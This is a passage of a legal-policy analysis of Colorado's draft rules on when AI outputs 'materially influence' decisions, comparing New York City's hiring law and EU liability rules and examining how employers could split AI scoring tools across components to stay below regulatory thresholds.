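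Standard 2 doesn't define "significantly" larger. In the hiring example, the interview and reference check together account for 60 points and the AI score for 40, so lawyers could argue either way. An equal share would probably be enough for coverage. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the main text of the August draft, includes a sample notice for an employer that weights an AI score equally with its interviewers' scores. Under New York's rule, an employer can avoid an audit by giving the two equal weight.

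Part of Standard 1 is badly drafted. If the decision went against the AI output, the third condition isn't met, so there is no presumption to rebut on that ground. The ground that the decision-maker never saw the output is also open to misuse. Suppose an AI tool rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants and the interviewer never sees their scores. The employer might try to rely on this ground, although no person decided anything about those 900 people. The argument should fail, because the employer plainly used the output.

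### A reviewer who reads the AI score first

Suppose a manager reads a candidate's unfavourable AI score, then the application, the interview notes and the reference, and rejects the candidate. The presumption arises under both standards, because the score was about this candidate, the manager saw it before deciding, and the rejection was consistent with it.

Under Standard 1, the employer would have trouble proving that the manager decided independently of the score. The manager saw the score, recorded no earlier judgement and applied no fixed cut-off, so the employer would need "other persuasive evidence" of independence. The manager's assurance would be weak evidence, since participants in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment followed AI recommendations they thought were poor. Good results on test files with planted errors would be more persuasive. Without such evidence, the act would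 probably cover the decision.

Under Standard 2, the employer could rebut the presumption much more easily. The manager studied substantial information besides the score and presumably had the authority and knowledge to act on it. If the interview and the reference were both bad, and therefore consistent with the rejection, the employer would probably succeed.

The answer is less clear if the interview was good and only the reference was bad. Without the AI score, this candidate would have met the employer's usual 51% standard. The other information seems to favour the candidate, so the employer would find it harder to call the rejection consistent with that information. The main strength of Standard 2 is that it makes somebody check whether the rest of the file supports the result.

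However, a file can support a result that the manager wouldn't have reached alone. If two candidates are closely matched, their files could justify choosing either one. The manager might choose the one with the better AI score and then find good reasons in the file. Under Standard 2, the AI's influence would count as de minimis, even though research suggests people are easily swayed in this kind of case.

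The presumption can miss partial influence under either standard. Suppose a leasing manager would have charged a $1,500 security deposit, but reads an AI recommendation of $2,500 and settles on $2,000. The AI raised the deposit by $500, but the landlord could argue that the presumption never arose because the decision wasn't consistent with the recommendation.

### The October draft and the hearing

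The department chose Standard 2 in its interim draft of 6 October. Crenshaw (2026) welcomed this choice on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. According to Crenshaw, the draft also borrowed from Standard 1 by letting an organisation rebut the presumption with a consistently applied cut-off, and it accepted "other contemporaneous evidence".

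The Chamber still wanted the department to remove the condition that the outcome be consistent with the AI output. Crenshaw repeated the objection that agreement doesn't show influence, and added that the condition "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". But the condition doesn't have to prove influence, because it is used to decide who must produce evidence, and the employer usually has that evidence. Crenshaw also feared that the presumption would remove the incentive for human review. This seems unlikely under Standard 2, because a careful review is the main way to rebut it.

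CCIA had asked for nearly the opposite. It wanted the rules to presume that a general-purpose AI tool doesn't trigger the act if a person keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the tool's output. The attorney general would then have to prove what had influenced the person.

Consumer groups thought the draft was too weak. Kara Williams, a lawyer at EPIC, testified at the public hearing on 26 October that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". In July, EPIC (2026) and two other groups had urged the department to use the rules to close loopholes in the act. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups at the hearing wanted more time to comply and worried about conflicts with existing laws.

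Standard 2 had therefore prevailed by the hearing, but only provisionally. The department had said in August that it might change the rules after the hearing, and the Colorado Attorney General's office promised on its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page to consider every comment received by 26 October. The attorney general must adopt rules on notices and human review by 1 January 2027. Rules on material influence are optional, so if the attorney general dropped them, the act's own definition would apply without a presumption.

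### Enforcement and xAI's lawsuit

Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended after the AI company xAI sued in April over the 2024 act. The new act probably isn't on hold, because the legislature repealed the provisions that xAI challenged before they took effect, and a suspension tied to them wouldn't obviously carry over to their replacement. In its October cover letter, as Crenshaw quotes it, the department also promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjusted. It would have had little reason to promise this if it had suspended enforcement altogether.

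Only the attorney general can enforce the act's duties, so the presumption mainly helps the attorney general and doesn't let a rejected candidate sue over a missing notice. An organisation usually gets 60 days to correct a violation that the attorney general thinks can be corrected, but the attorney general can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it needed another 0.4 of a full-time employee. The office can't investigate many managers' reasoning with so little extra staff time, which is a practical argument for making organisations produce the evidence.

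### Explaining the AI's role

Once a decision is covered, the organisation must describe the AI's role in any adverse outcome. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft would also require it to describe what part human reviewers and other automated systems played, and to give the main reasons for the result. If one of those reasons was a score, the notice must include it. An organisation that can't explain how the AI materially influenced the decision breaks the rule.

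An employer can't satisfy the duty by saying that nobody can measure the AI's influence. But the duty applies only if the decision is covered, so an employer that can't explain the influence has a reason to argue that there was none.

The department's sample notices set a lower standard than the rule. One tells an employee that her employer used an automated system to decide whether to promote her and that two people reviewed the decision. It lists her performance evaluations and a technical test as the reasons for denying the promotion. She couldn't tell from the notice whether the two reviewers would have promoted her without the AI's advice.

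An employer with a points system could give a much better explanation. It could tell the candidate with only a good interview that they had 35 points, needed 51, and would have had 75 with a favourable AI score.

The October draft would also let people request the final score, rank or recommendation about them. The Chamber wanted organisations to disclose only the categories of data behind it, because people could use the scores to work out how a fraud-detection or credit model operates. That risk is real for fraud scores, but the case for disclosing hiring scores seems stronger. The presumption requires, among other things, that the result was consistent with the score, and a candidate who never sees the score can't tell whether it was.

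### Meaningful human review

A person who receives an adverse outcome can also ask for "meaningful human review", as far as commercially reasonable. Under the act, the reviewer must be trained and have the authority to change the decision. They must consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". They also need enough information to understand the AI output's purpose, its limitations, and the main factors behind it.

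This review happens after the original decision and doesn't exempt it from the act, whereas adequate human involvement would exempt a decision from California's rules. Standard 2 blurs this difference because its rebuttal evidence, much like California's three requirements, concerns the decision-maker's authority, knowledge and study of other information. An employer that gives every file to a qualified manager could therefore escape the act, and the candidate would lose the right to have someone else review the decision. Yet Standard 2 doesn't expressly forbid the manager from defaulting to the AI output.

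The August draft set stricter conditions for the later review. Whenever feasible, the reviewer had to be someone who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who did. The organisation had to protect the reviewer from pressure and retaliation, and no automated decision-making tool could assist with the review. The reviewer had to give reasons specific to the affected person's evidence within 45 days. An organisation that thought a review would be commercially unreasonable had to prove it.

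Some of the department's other ideas are weaker. In one example, a shop's AI tool refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer confirms that the tool worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the required level, and doesn't have to consider anything else. Such a review would catch a technical fault but not an unreasonable cut-off. The draft also treats a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful, although a reviewer could reverse decisions at random. Crenshaw thought the October version was still more prescriptive than the act, and quoted no research on what makes reviews work.

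### Dividing fault between developer and employer

Influence matters again if a candidate sues for discrimination. The act requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers, but a developer is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to, and if the tool materially influenced the decision.

A rule written to determine who must send notices could therefore also determine whether a developer pays damages. Under Standard 2, a developer could argue that its score was de minimis because the interview mattered significantly more, even if a flaw in the score was a but-for cause of the rejection. The act doesn't specify whether a court hearing a private discrimination case would have to apply the department's presumption.

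The act also doesn't create joint and several liability, which lets a claimant collect the full amount from any one responsible party. It does leave such liability in place where existing law allows it. Suppose a jury assigns 60% of the fault for a $90,000 loss to the employer and 40% to a bankrupt developer. Without joint and several liability, the candidate would recover only $54,000.

Chang suggested that developers and employers could mostly divide liability by contract. Colorado has limited this by voiding clauses that make one side pay for the other's unlawful discrimination. A small shop that buys a standard hiring package therefore can't sign away its protection. A developer can still rely on such a clause if it supplied the required documentation and the employer used the tool in a way the developer never intended. Both sides can still buy insurance.

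### The EU's presumptions for defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. If the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence.

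Under the directive, a court must presume a defect if the defendant refuses to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a claimant has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it if the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

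Claimants must prove more under the directive than under Colorado's draft, which doesn't require the attorney general to have evidence of a defect. But the directive is stricter about human involvement, because a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes an injured person by showing that a third party's conduct also contributed. If a faulty diagnostic tool misses a tumour and a doctor carelessly relies on it, the patient can claim the full loss from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the doctor.

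The directive wouldn't help most rejected candidates. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data. Discrimination and purely financial losses don't qualify by themselves.

The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. But its preamble said there was no need to cover cases in which a person considered the AI's advice and then acted, because claimants could trace the harm to that person. This reasoning was doubtful, since identifying the person who signed a decision doesn't show how much the AI influenced them. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

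### The right to an explanation in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

EU law does more to help people get evidence about the AI output itself. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. She asked the credit company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, to explain the result.

The CJEU held that the GDPR entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had *actually applied* to her data, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. The court suggested that the company could tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. That explanation would be close to a but-for test. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then balances the two sides' interests.

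For a job candidate, this would explain the AI score but not its effect on the manager. The right also applies only to automated decisions, so an employer could answer that a person had made the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to covering the score's effect, because it lets people ask the deployers of most listed high-risk systems to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affected them. The employer would still need to know how the score had affected the manager.

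### Records that would settle a dispute

Colorado's act requires deployers to keep the records they reasonably need to show compliance. Its examples include logs of changes to the AI tool and identifiers for the version the deployer used. These would help an expert rerun the right version, but they wouldn't show what the manager did with the score.

The August draft is more specific about human reviews after an adverse outcome. The organisation must record who the reviewer was, what training they had, when they did the review, what evidence was available, and why they confirmed or changed the decision. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, filed a comment asking for records of what reviewers "actually considered" (Contestability's *Making review rights usable*). It is useful to distinguish this from what was available, because an employer can prove that a reference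 was in the file without proving that anyone read it.

Similar records of the original decision would help even more. The best would be a provisional judgement that the manager records before seeing the AI score and can't edit afterwards. It could help either side, since an employer whose manager had already written "reject" has a good answer to a candidate who claims the AI caused the rejection. Where there is no provisional judgement, access logs could help, because a manager who opened a twelve-page file for twenty seconds can't plausibly claim to have studied it.

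Standard 1 encourages employers to keep this kind of record because it lists an earlier judgement as the first ground for rebuttal. Standard 2 doesn't mention earlier judgements, so an employer might try to satisfy it with a job description, a training certificate and a complete file, which show only that the manager could have reached an independent view. The October draft refers to contemporaneous evidence, which could include a provisional judgement, but employers have little reason to collect one if weaker evidence is enough.

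The department could keep Standard 2 and still ask for better proof. For example, it could require managers to record a provisional judgement in one of every twenty files, which would produce 200 comparisons a year for an employer that handled 4,000 applications. If managers moved towards the AI score in 30 of them, the employer would struggle to call the AI's influence de minimis. But a candidate whose file wasn't in the sample would still lack direct evidence about their own rejection.

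## Whether predominance thresholds reward splitting AI influence across components

New York's comparison of weights and Colorado's presumption both apply to one AI output at a time, but an employer can choose how many outputs to use. If it replaces one AI tool with two smaller ones, both may fall below a threshold that the original exceeded, even if every candidate gets the same result. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned New York City about this in 2022.

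### Dividing a 40-point score

Suppose the employer in the hiring example replaces its 40-point AI tool with two 20-point tools, one for skills and one for experience. The interviewer is still worth 35 points and the reference check 25, and a candidate still needs 51.

The interviewer now has the largest single weight. New York's rule covers a tool whose output has more weight than any other criterion, so it covers neither tool and the employer no longer needs a bias audit. AI still supplies 40 of the 100 points, and if the two tools always agree, nobody's total changes.

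The employer doesn't have to divide the points evenly. Tools worth 35 and 5 points would be enough, because the larger one would only tie with the interviewer, and a tie isn't "more" weight. A majority test has the same weakness. A 60-point AI score outweighs everything else combined, but if the employer divides it into two 30-point scores, each is outweighed by the other 70 points.

The city might not accept this. Its rule refers to a "simplified output", such as a score or ranking. If the employer's software adds the two AI scores into a 40-point subtotal, the city could treat that subtotal as the output. An employer that enters the scores on separate lines would have a better argument, even though it makes the same decisions.

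Splitting also changes the Shapley-Shubik index, which measures how often an input brings a candidate up to the pass mark. Before the split, each of the three inputs had an index of 1/3. After the split, a candidate can advance with a good interview and any one other favourable input, or with all three of the other inputs favourable. The interviewer's index rises to 1/2, and the reference check and the two AI tools have 1/6 each.

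The AI's combined index is still 1/3, so the interviewer's added power came entirely from the reference check. But the employer could now truthfully say that the interviewer has three times the power of either AI tool. This comparison assumes the tools can disagree. If they never do, they act as one 40-point input, and the AI, the interviewer and the reference check still have equal power.

### Tests that are harder to avoid

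Tests of causation are harder to evade by splitting AI influence across components than tests that compare weights. The table compares one 40-point tool with two ways of dividing it. Candidate A's only favourable input is a good interview, and Candidate B has none.

| Test | One 40-point tool | Two 20-point tools | Tools worth 14, 13 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest single factor | Yes | No | No |
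| But-for cause of A's rejection | Yes | Yes, each tool | No tool alone |
| Degree of responsibility for A's rejection | 1 | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Degree of responsibility for B's rejection | 1/2 | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| NESS cause of both rejections | Yes | Yes, each tool | Yes, each tool |
| Combined Shapley-Shubik index | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/5 |

Dividing the tool in two does not change the result of the but-for test. Candidate A has 35 points, and reversing either 20-point score would raise the total to 55. But if the employer divides the AI score into three, reversing one score raises the total to 49 at most. No tool is then a but-for cause of the rejection, although the candidate would have had 75 points if all three scores had been favourable.

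A court could deal with this by asking what would have happened if all the AI scores had been different. That seems reasonable if one developer supplied all three tools, or if the candidate is suing the employer that chose them. It is harder to justify against three unconnected developers, each of which could say that correcting its own tool would have changed nothing.

The NESS test doesn't need this adjustment. For Candidate A, the bad reference and any two unfavourable AI scores are sufficient for rejection, because they leave 49 points at most. If any one of those three conditions is removed, the other two are not sufficient. Each AI score belongs to two such sets, so each is a cause. The degree of responsibility, however, falls when the employer divides the AI score into three, because more of the other inputs have to change before any one tool becomes decisive.

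A law that covers every real contribution can still reward splitting AI influence if it exempts trivial contributions. An employer could replace an AI model's single score for each candidate with forty questions to the model, giving one point for each favourable answer. Each answer would look like a de minimis factor, though together they would count as much as the single score.

### When splitting increases a voter's power

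Computer scientists have studied this kind of splitting in weighted voting games, in which a proposal passes if its supporters together have enough votes. A voter might divide their votes between two identities to gain power, which researchers call a "false-name manipulation". Bachrach and Elkind (2008) examined how this affects voting power as measured by the Shapley-Shubik index. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (Aziz and Paterson, 2009) examined the effect on the Banzhaf index, and the four researchers later published their results together.

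Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, show that splitting can raise a voter's total power, lower it or leave it unchanged. All three results are possible in the hiring example, depending on the pass mark:

| Points needed | AI's index as one 40-point tool | Combined index of two 20-point tools |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 76 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
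| 81 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

With a pass mark of 81, a candidate passes only if every input is favourable, so each input has a veto. Splitting the AI into two tools gives it two of the four vetoes instead of one of three. With a pass mark of 76, a candidate with a good interview and a good reference needs a favourable result from only one of the two tools, which makes each tool much less powerful.

Aziz and colleagues also prove that when one of n voters splits in two, that voter's Shapley-Shubik index can rise by a factor of at most 2n/(n + 1) and fall by a factor of at most (n + 1)/2. For three inputs, the limits are a 50% increase and a halving, so the last two rows of the table show the most extreme results possible.

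Whether splitting helps can also depend on the index. The Shapley-Shubik index counts the orders of arrival in which a voter is decisive, while the Banzhaf index counts the combinations of other voters in which that voter is decisive. Aziz and colleagues give an example with one two-vote member and four one-vote members, in which a proposal needs five of the six votes. If the two-vote member splits into two one-vote members, their combined share of power falls from 40% to 33% on the Shapley-Shubik index but rises from 29% to 33% on the Banzhaf index. An expert could therefore correctly say that splitting had increased or reduced the AI's influence, depending on the index chosen.

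Finding a split that increases power can be hard. Aziz and colleagues prove that even deciding whether one exists is "NP-hard", which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every set of weights. But they show that the problem is manageable when the weights are small whole numbers. There are only 20 ways to divide 40 points between two tools, and an employer could check them all in a spreadsheet.

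An employer trying to avoid a law has an easier problem than the voters in these games, who want more power. The employer wants each AI tool to look less powerful without changing its decisions, so it only has to get the largest piece below the law's threshold.

### What employers did in New York

New York City's hiring law offers the best evidence on whether employers avoid thresholds like this. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students checked the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, a few months after the law took effect. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined job seeker might. They found bias audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

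The study doesn't show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used AI tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover their tools. An employer could also have emailed its notices to applicants, which the students wouldn't have seen because they didn't apply for jobs. The paper uses the term "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one. The sample was also largely companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other employers.

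The researchers then asked employers to correct any mistakes. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Two supplied audits the students had missed, and one said it had chosen not to use its AI tools for jobs in the city.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) write in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that employers have "unfettered discretion" to determine whether the law covers them. That is true initially, since employers don't have to register their tools or explain why they think they are exempt. But the city can still disagree, at least in theory.

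In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of their complaints about AI hiring tools never reached the department responsible. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

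All 32 companies had published bias audits, so the review shows that employers who accepted that the law covered them may have complied badly. It does not cover employers who decided they were exempt, among whom one would expect to find splitting.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations nobody had complained about. This makes its claim about non-compliance less convincing, because a department that relies on complaints and gets very few is unlikely to find much evidence.

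### Splitting and simpler ways to avoid the law

An employer can stay outside the New York law, or fail to comply with it, in several ways:

| What the employer does | Evidence from New York |
|---|---|
| Splits a tool so that no part is the heaviest factor | No documented case |
| Keeps the tool but describes it as advisory | 23 of 26 employers said the law didn't apply, though some were probably right |
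| Pays for an audit but doesn't publish it | Several auditors said that clients had done this |
| Publishes an inadequate audit | At least 17 potential problems among 32 companies |

Nobody seems to have documented an employer splitting an AI tool to stay below a legal threshold, in New York or elsewhere. This isn't strong evidence that it never happens, because employers don't have to report how many tools they use or how much weight each one has. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, and the researchers could ask about splitting.

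Still, employers have little reason to split their tools when easier methods exist. Many have no written weights, so they can say that their managers treat the interview as the most important factor. Winters, Cavello and Richardson, in a history of these legal definitions for Aspen Digital, describe a similar weakness in a 2019 federal bill, which companies could have avoided by describing their processes as less automated than they were. An employer with a points system could move five points from the AI score to the reference check, which is cheaper than buying a second tool.

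Some employers may have described their tools wrongly without meaning to avoid the law. The students found several notices in which a company said it didn't rely *solely* on AI. That doesn't exempt a tool, because the law also covers one that is given more weight than any other factor. One employer published a bias audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

Employers also have a reason to withhold a bad audit. It might help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, and losing could cost much more than a fine. Of the 386 ratios in the published audits, only nine fell below the 80% rule of thumb for comparing groups' selection rates. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. If the auditors are right, employers with good results were probably more willing to publish them.

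### Ordinary reasons for using several tools

A regulator shouldn't assume that an employer with several AI tools is trying to avoid the law. An employer might buy a coding test from one company and a tool that checks professional licences from another because neither sells both. Separate tools can also be easier to test and replace. If the coding test turns out to be unfair to older candidates, the employer can drop it without changing anything else.

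Even a single tool may have several stages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes one that sorts applications by type of job, sends each to a suitable algorithm, calculates a score and compares it with a cut-off. The developer may regard this as one product, although it contains several models.

A single AI model can also produce several scores at once. Gaebler and colleagues asked language models to assess 801 real applications for teaching jobs. The models scored each candidate's experience, professionalism and fit, and gave an overall recommendation. The researchers analysed only the overall recommendation and asked for the other scores because this tends to improve results. An employer could copy the method for the same reason, then list the model's scores as separate criteria. Under a law that counted outputs rather than tools, one model would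 then count as several factors.

### Adding up the AI inputs

The most direct remedy is to add up all the AI inputs before applying the threshold. Two 20-point tools would then count as 40 points, so New York's rule would cover them again and the employer would gain nothing by dividing the score further.

A legislature would also have to decide whether to add up the human inputs. Suppose three AI tools and seven human criteria are worth 10 points each. If the law adds up only the AI inputs, they become the heaviest factor with just 30% of the weight. If it adds up the human inputs too, it becomes a majority test and no longer covers the original 40-point score. Adding up only the AI inputs is defensible if the aim is to get AI tools audited, but it would then be hard to claim that the law covers only AI that predominates.

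Measures of power can't be added as simply as points. With a pass mark of 81, the separate indexes of the two 20-point tools add up to 1/2, but treating the tools as a single input and recalculating gives the AI an index of 1/3. Recalculating seems better, because the employer then can't affect the result by changing the number of tools.

The hardest part is deciding which components to group together. Grouping tools by developer would let an employer avoid the rule by using two suppliers. Grouping them by underlying model would be more accurate, since two suppliers may build on the same language model, but the employer may not know this. A regulator could look at how often the tools agree, but two independent tools might agree because they both rate a strong candidate highly.

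A simpler rule would add up every AI output that evaluates the same person for the same decision, regardless of who made the tools or why the employer bought them. It would leave out a tool that only schedules interviews, but it would include minor scores that the employer had never thought of as part of its main AI system. Employers would have to keep a list of these outputs, and smaller ones might need their suppliers' help.

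This rule would still not count AI influence inside a human score. Suppose the interviewer reads an AI summary of the application and then gives the candidate a low mark. The interview's 35 points would count as human, even if the summary had left out the candidate's best work. Colorado's exclusion for tools that only summarise information would make this hard to fix. Counting the whole interview as AI would be a poor solution, because the interviewer may have barely looked at the summary.

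### Testing the whole process

A regulator could test the results of the whole process instead of dividing the decision into components. This would also catch problems that separate audits miss. In Credo AI's example, two stages each satisfy the four-fifths rule, but together they select women at about 66% of the rate for men.

Cen and Alur say New York's rules don't state whether an audit has to cover the tool alone, the whole decision or something in between. They argue that auditors should at least be able to choose an AI system's inputs and see its outputs. Auditors can do this without knowing how the system works, so they could test three connected tools as easily as one.

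A process that includes people is much harder to test. Cen and Alur point out that an auditor would have to gather everyone involved in hiring and ask them to assess a set of test applications. This takes a long time, and people may behave better than usual because they know they are being tested. Past hiring results are easier to analyse, but a small employer may have too few to show a pattern.

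A test of the whole process also doesn't show what caused a problem. If women advance at 66% of the rate for men, the employer still has to find out whether the AI tools or the interviewers caused the gap. And a law that required such tests only from employers that use AI would still have to define which uses of AI count.

The 2022 version of the federal Algorithmic Accountability Act, which did not pass, tried to solve this with a broad definition. It would have required companies to assess any process that used an automated system to make an important decision. According to Winters and colleagues, a system would have counted if its result served "as a basis for" the decision, regardless of its weight relative to other factors. Companies therefore could not have avoided the requirement by splitting AI influence across components. The bill limited the burden by applying only to companies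 above a certain size, so it would not have protected a candidate rejected by a small company.

*Null Compliance* recommends something similar for New York: covering any system that turns information about job seekers into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This would address relabelling as well as splitting, but it would also require an audit of a 1-point score. A legislature could reduce that burden by requiring only a notice for minor tools, though the rule defining minor tools would then need its own protection against splitting.

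### Banning deliberate splitting

US banking law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and someone who wanted to avoid a report could split $18,000 into two deposits of $9,000. Banks must therefore add together cash deposits that they know one person made on the same business day, whatever the reason for them. Breaking up deposits to evade the report is also a crime, called "structuring", even if the person earned the money lawfully.

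An AI law could copy both parts by automatically adding up all the AI scores used in one decision and banning employers from rearranging their tools to avoid the threshold. The ban would help against tricks that the addition rule doesn't cover, such as moving part of an AI score into the interviewer's form.

The main drawback of a rule against deliberately splitting AI tools to avoid the threshold is that somebody has to prove why the employer split them. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction for structuring, which means splitting cash transactions to avoid having them reported, because the government hadn't proved that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed the need to prove that knowledge later the same year, but prosecutors still have to show that the defendant intended to evade the reporting rule. An AI regulator might find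 an email that mentions the threshold. Otherwise, it would have to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as an employer replacing one tool with two from the same supplier just before the law took effect and getting identical results.

The structuring law has also harmed innocent people. The US tax authority seized money from small businesses that had frequently deposited cash from lawful sales, and Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. An AI law could be milder, with civil fines and a defence for employers that show an ordinary business reason for using several tools. But almost any employer could suggest such a reason, so the defence would need some evidence from the time of the purchase.

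The comparison with banking is weakest on detection. Dollars are easy to add up and the bank sees every deposit, but AI influence has no common unit unless the employer uses points, and usually no outside party sees how the employer combines its tools. A ban on splitting would achieve little in a city that finds out about violations mainly through complaints.

### Colorado's rule for component makers

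Colorado's AI act defines "developer" to include a company that makes a component designed or marketed for use in a covered AI system. Such a company normally has to provide documentation about matters such as the component's known limitations. A supplier of a scoring model therefore can't avoid this duty by saying that another company built the rest of the system.

An exception applies if somebody built the component into a covered system without the maker's "actual knowledge". This protects, for example, a company that sells general text-extraction software and doesn't know that a customer uses it to assess job candidates. But it also gives component makers a reason not to ask how customers use their products. The same act uses a stricter standard for software updates, requiring developers to tell deployers about changes that they know *or reasonably should know* are likely to matter. Applying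 that standard to components would discourage deliberate ignorance, but makers of general-purpose software might have to investigate thousands of customers. A compromise would be to apply it only to components that score or rank people.

The component clause doesn't prevent an employer from splitting its AI influence, because it applies only if the components form part of a covered system. If the employer treats two 20-point tools as separate systems, and neither materially influences the decision by itself, there is no covered system for them to belong to. The attorney general could argue that the two tools are one system. The act partly supports this, because it defines a covered system as "technology" without requiring it to be a single product. But its definition of material influence refers to "an" output, which favours the employer.

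Standard 2, one of the two options the Colorado Department of Law put out for comment in August, could make splitting more attractive. Under it, an AI output may be de minimis if other factors "independent of the ADMT output" played a significantly larger role. If an AI score counts for 40 of 100 points, the other factors are worth 60, or one and a half times as much. Splitting that score into two 20-point scores leaves 80 points to weigh against each, or four times as much.

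The same wording might let an employer use one AI tool's output to rebut the presumption about another's. Under Standard 2, the Colorado Department of Law would let an employer rebut the presumption with evidence that the manager had reviewed substantial information "other than the ADMT output". The experience score could count as such information for the skills score, and vice versa. An employer could then claim that the manager had reviewed independent evidence for each score, even if the manager had read only AI outputs. The department could easily close this gap by writing "any ADMT output" instead of "the ADMT output" and requiring employers to consider all such outputs together.

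This would also matter when the tools belong to different companies. In August, the department asked who should be responsible if a staffing agency runs an AI tool and an employer relies on its output, which the act doesn't expressly address. Suppose the agency's tool supplies 20 points and the employer's tool supplies another 20. Neither company could apply a combined threshold unless one of them were required to collect information about both tools. The employer is the better choice because it makes the final decision, but the agency would have to tell the employer that the score came from an AI tool.
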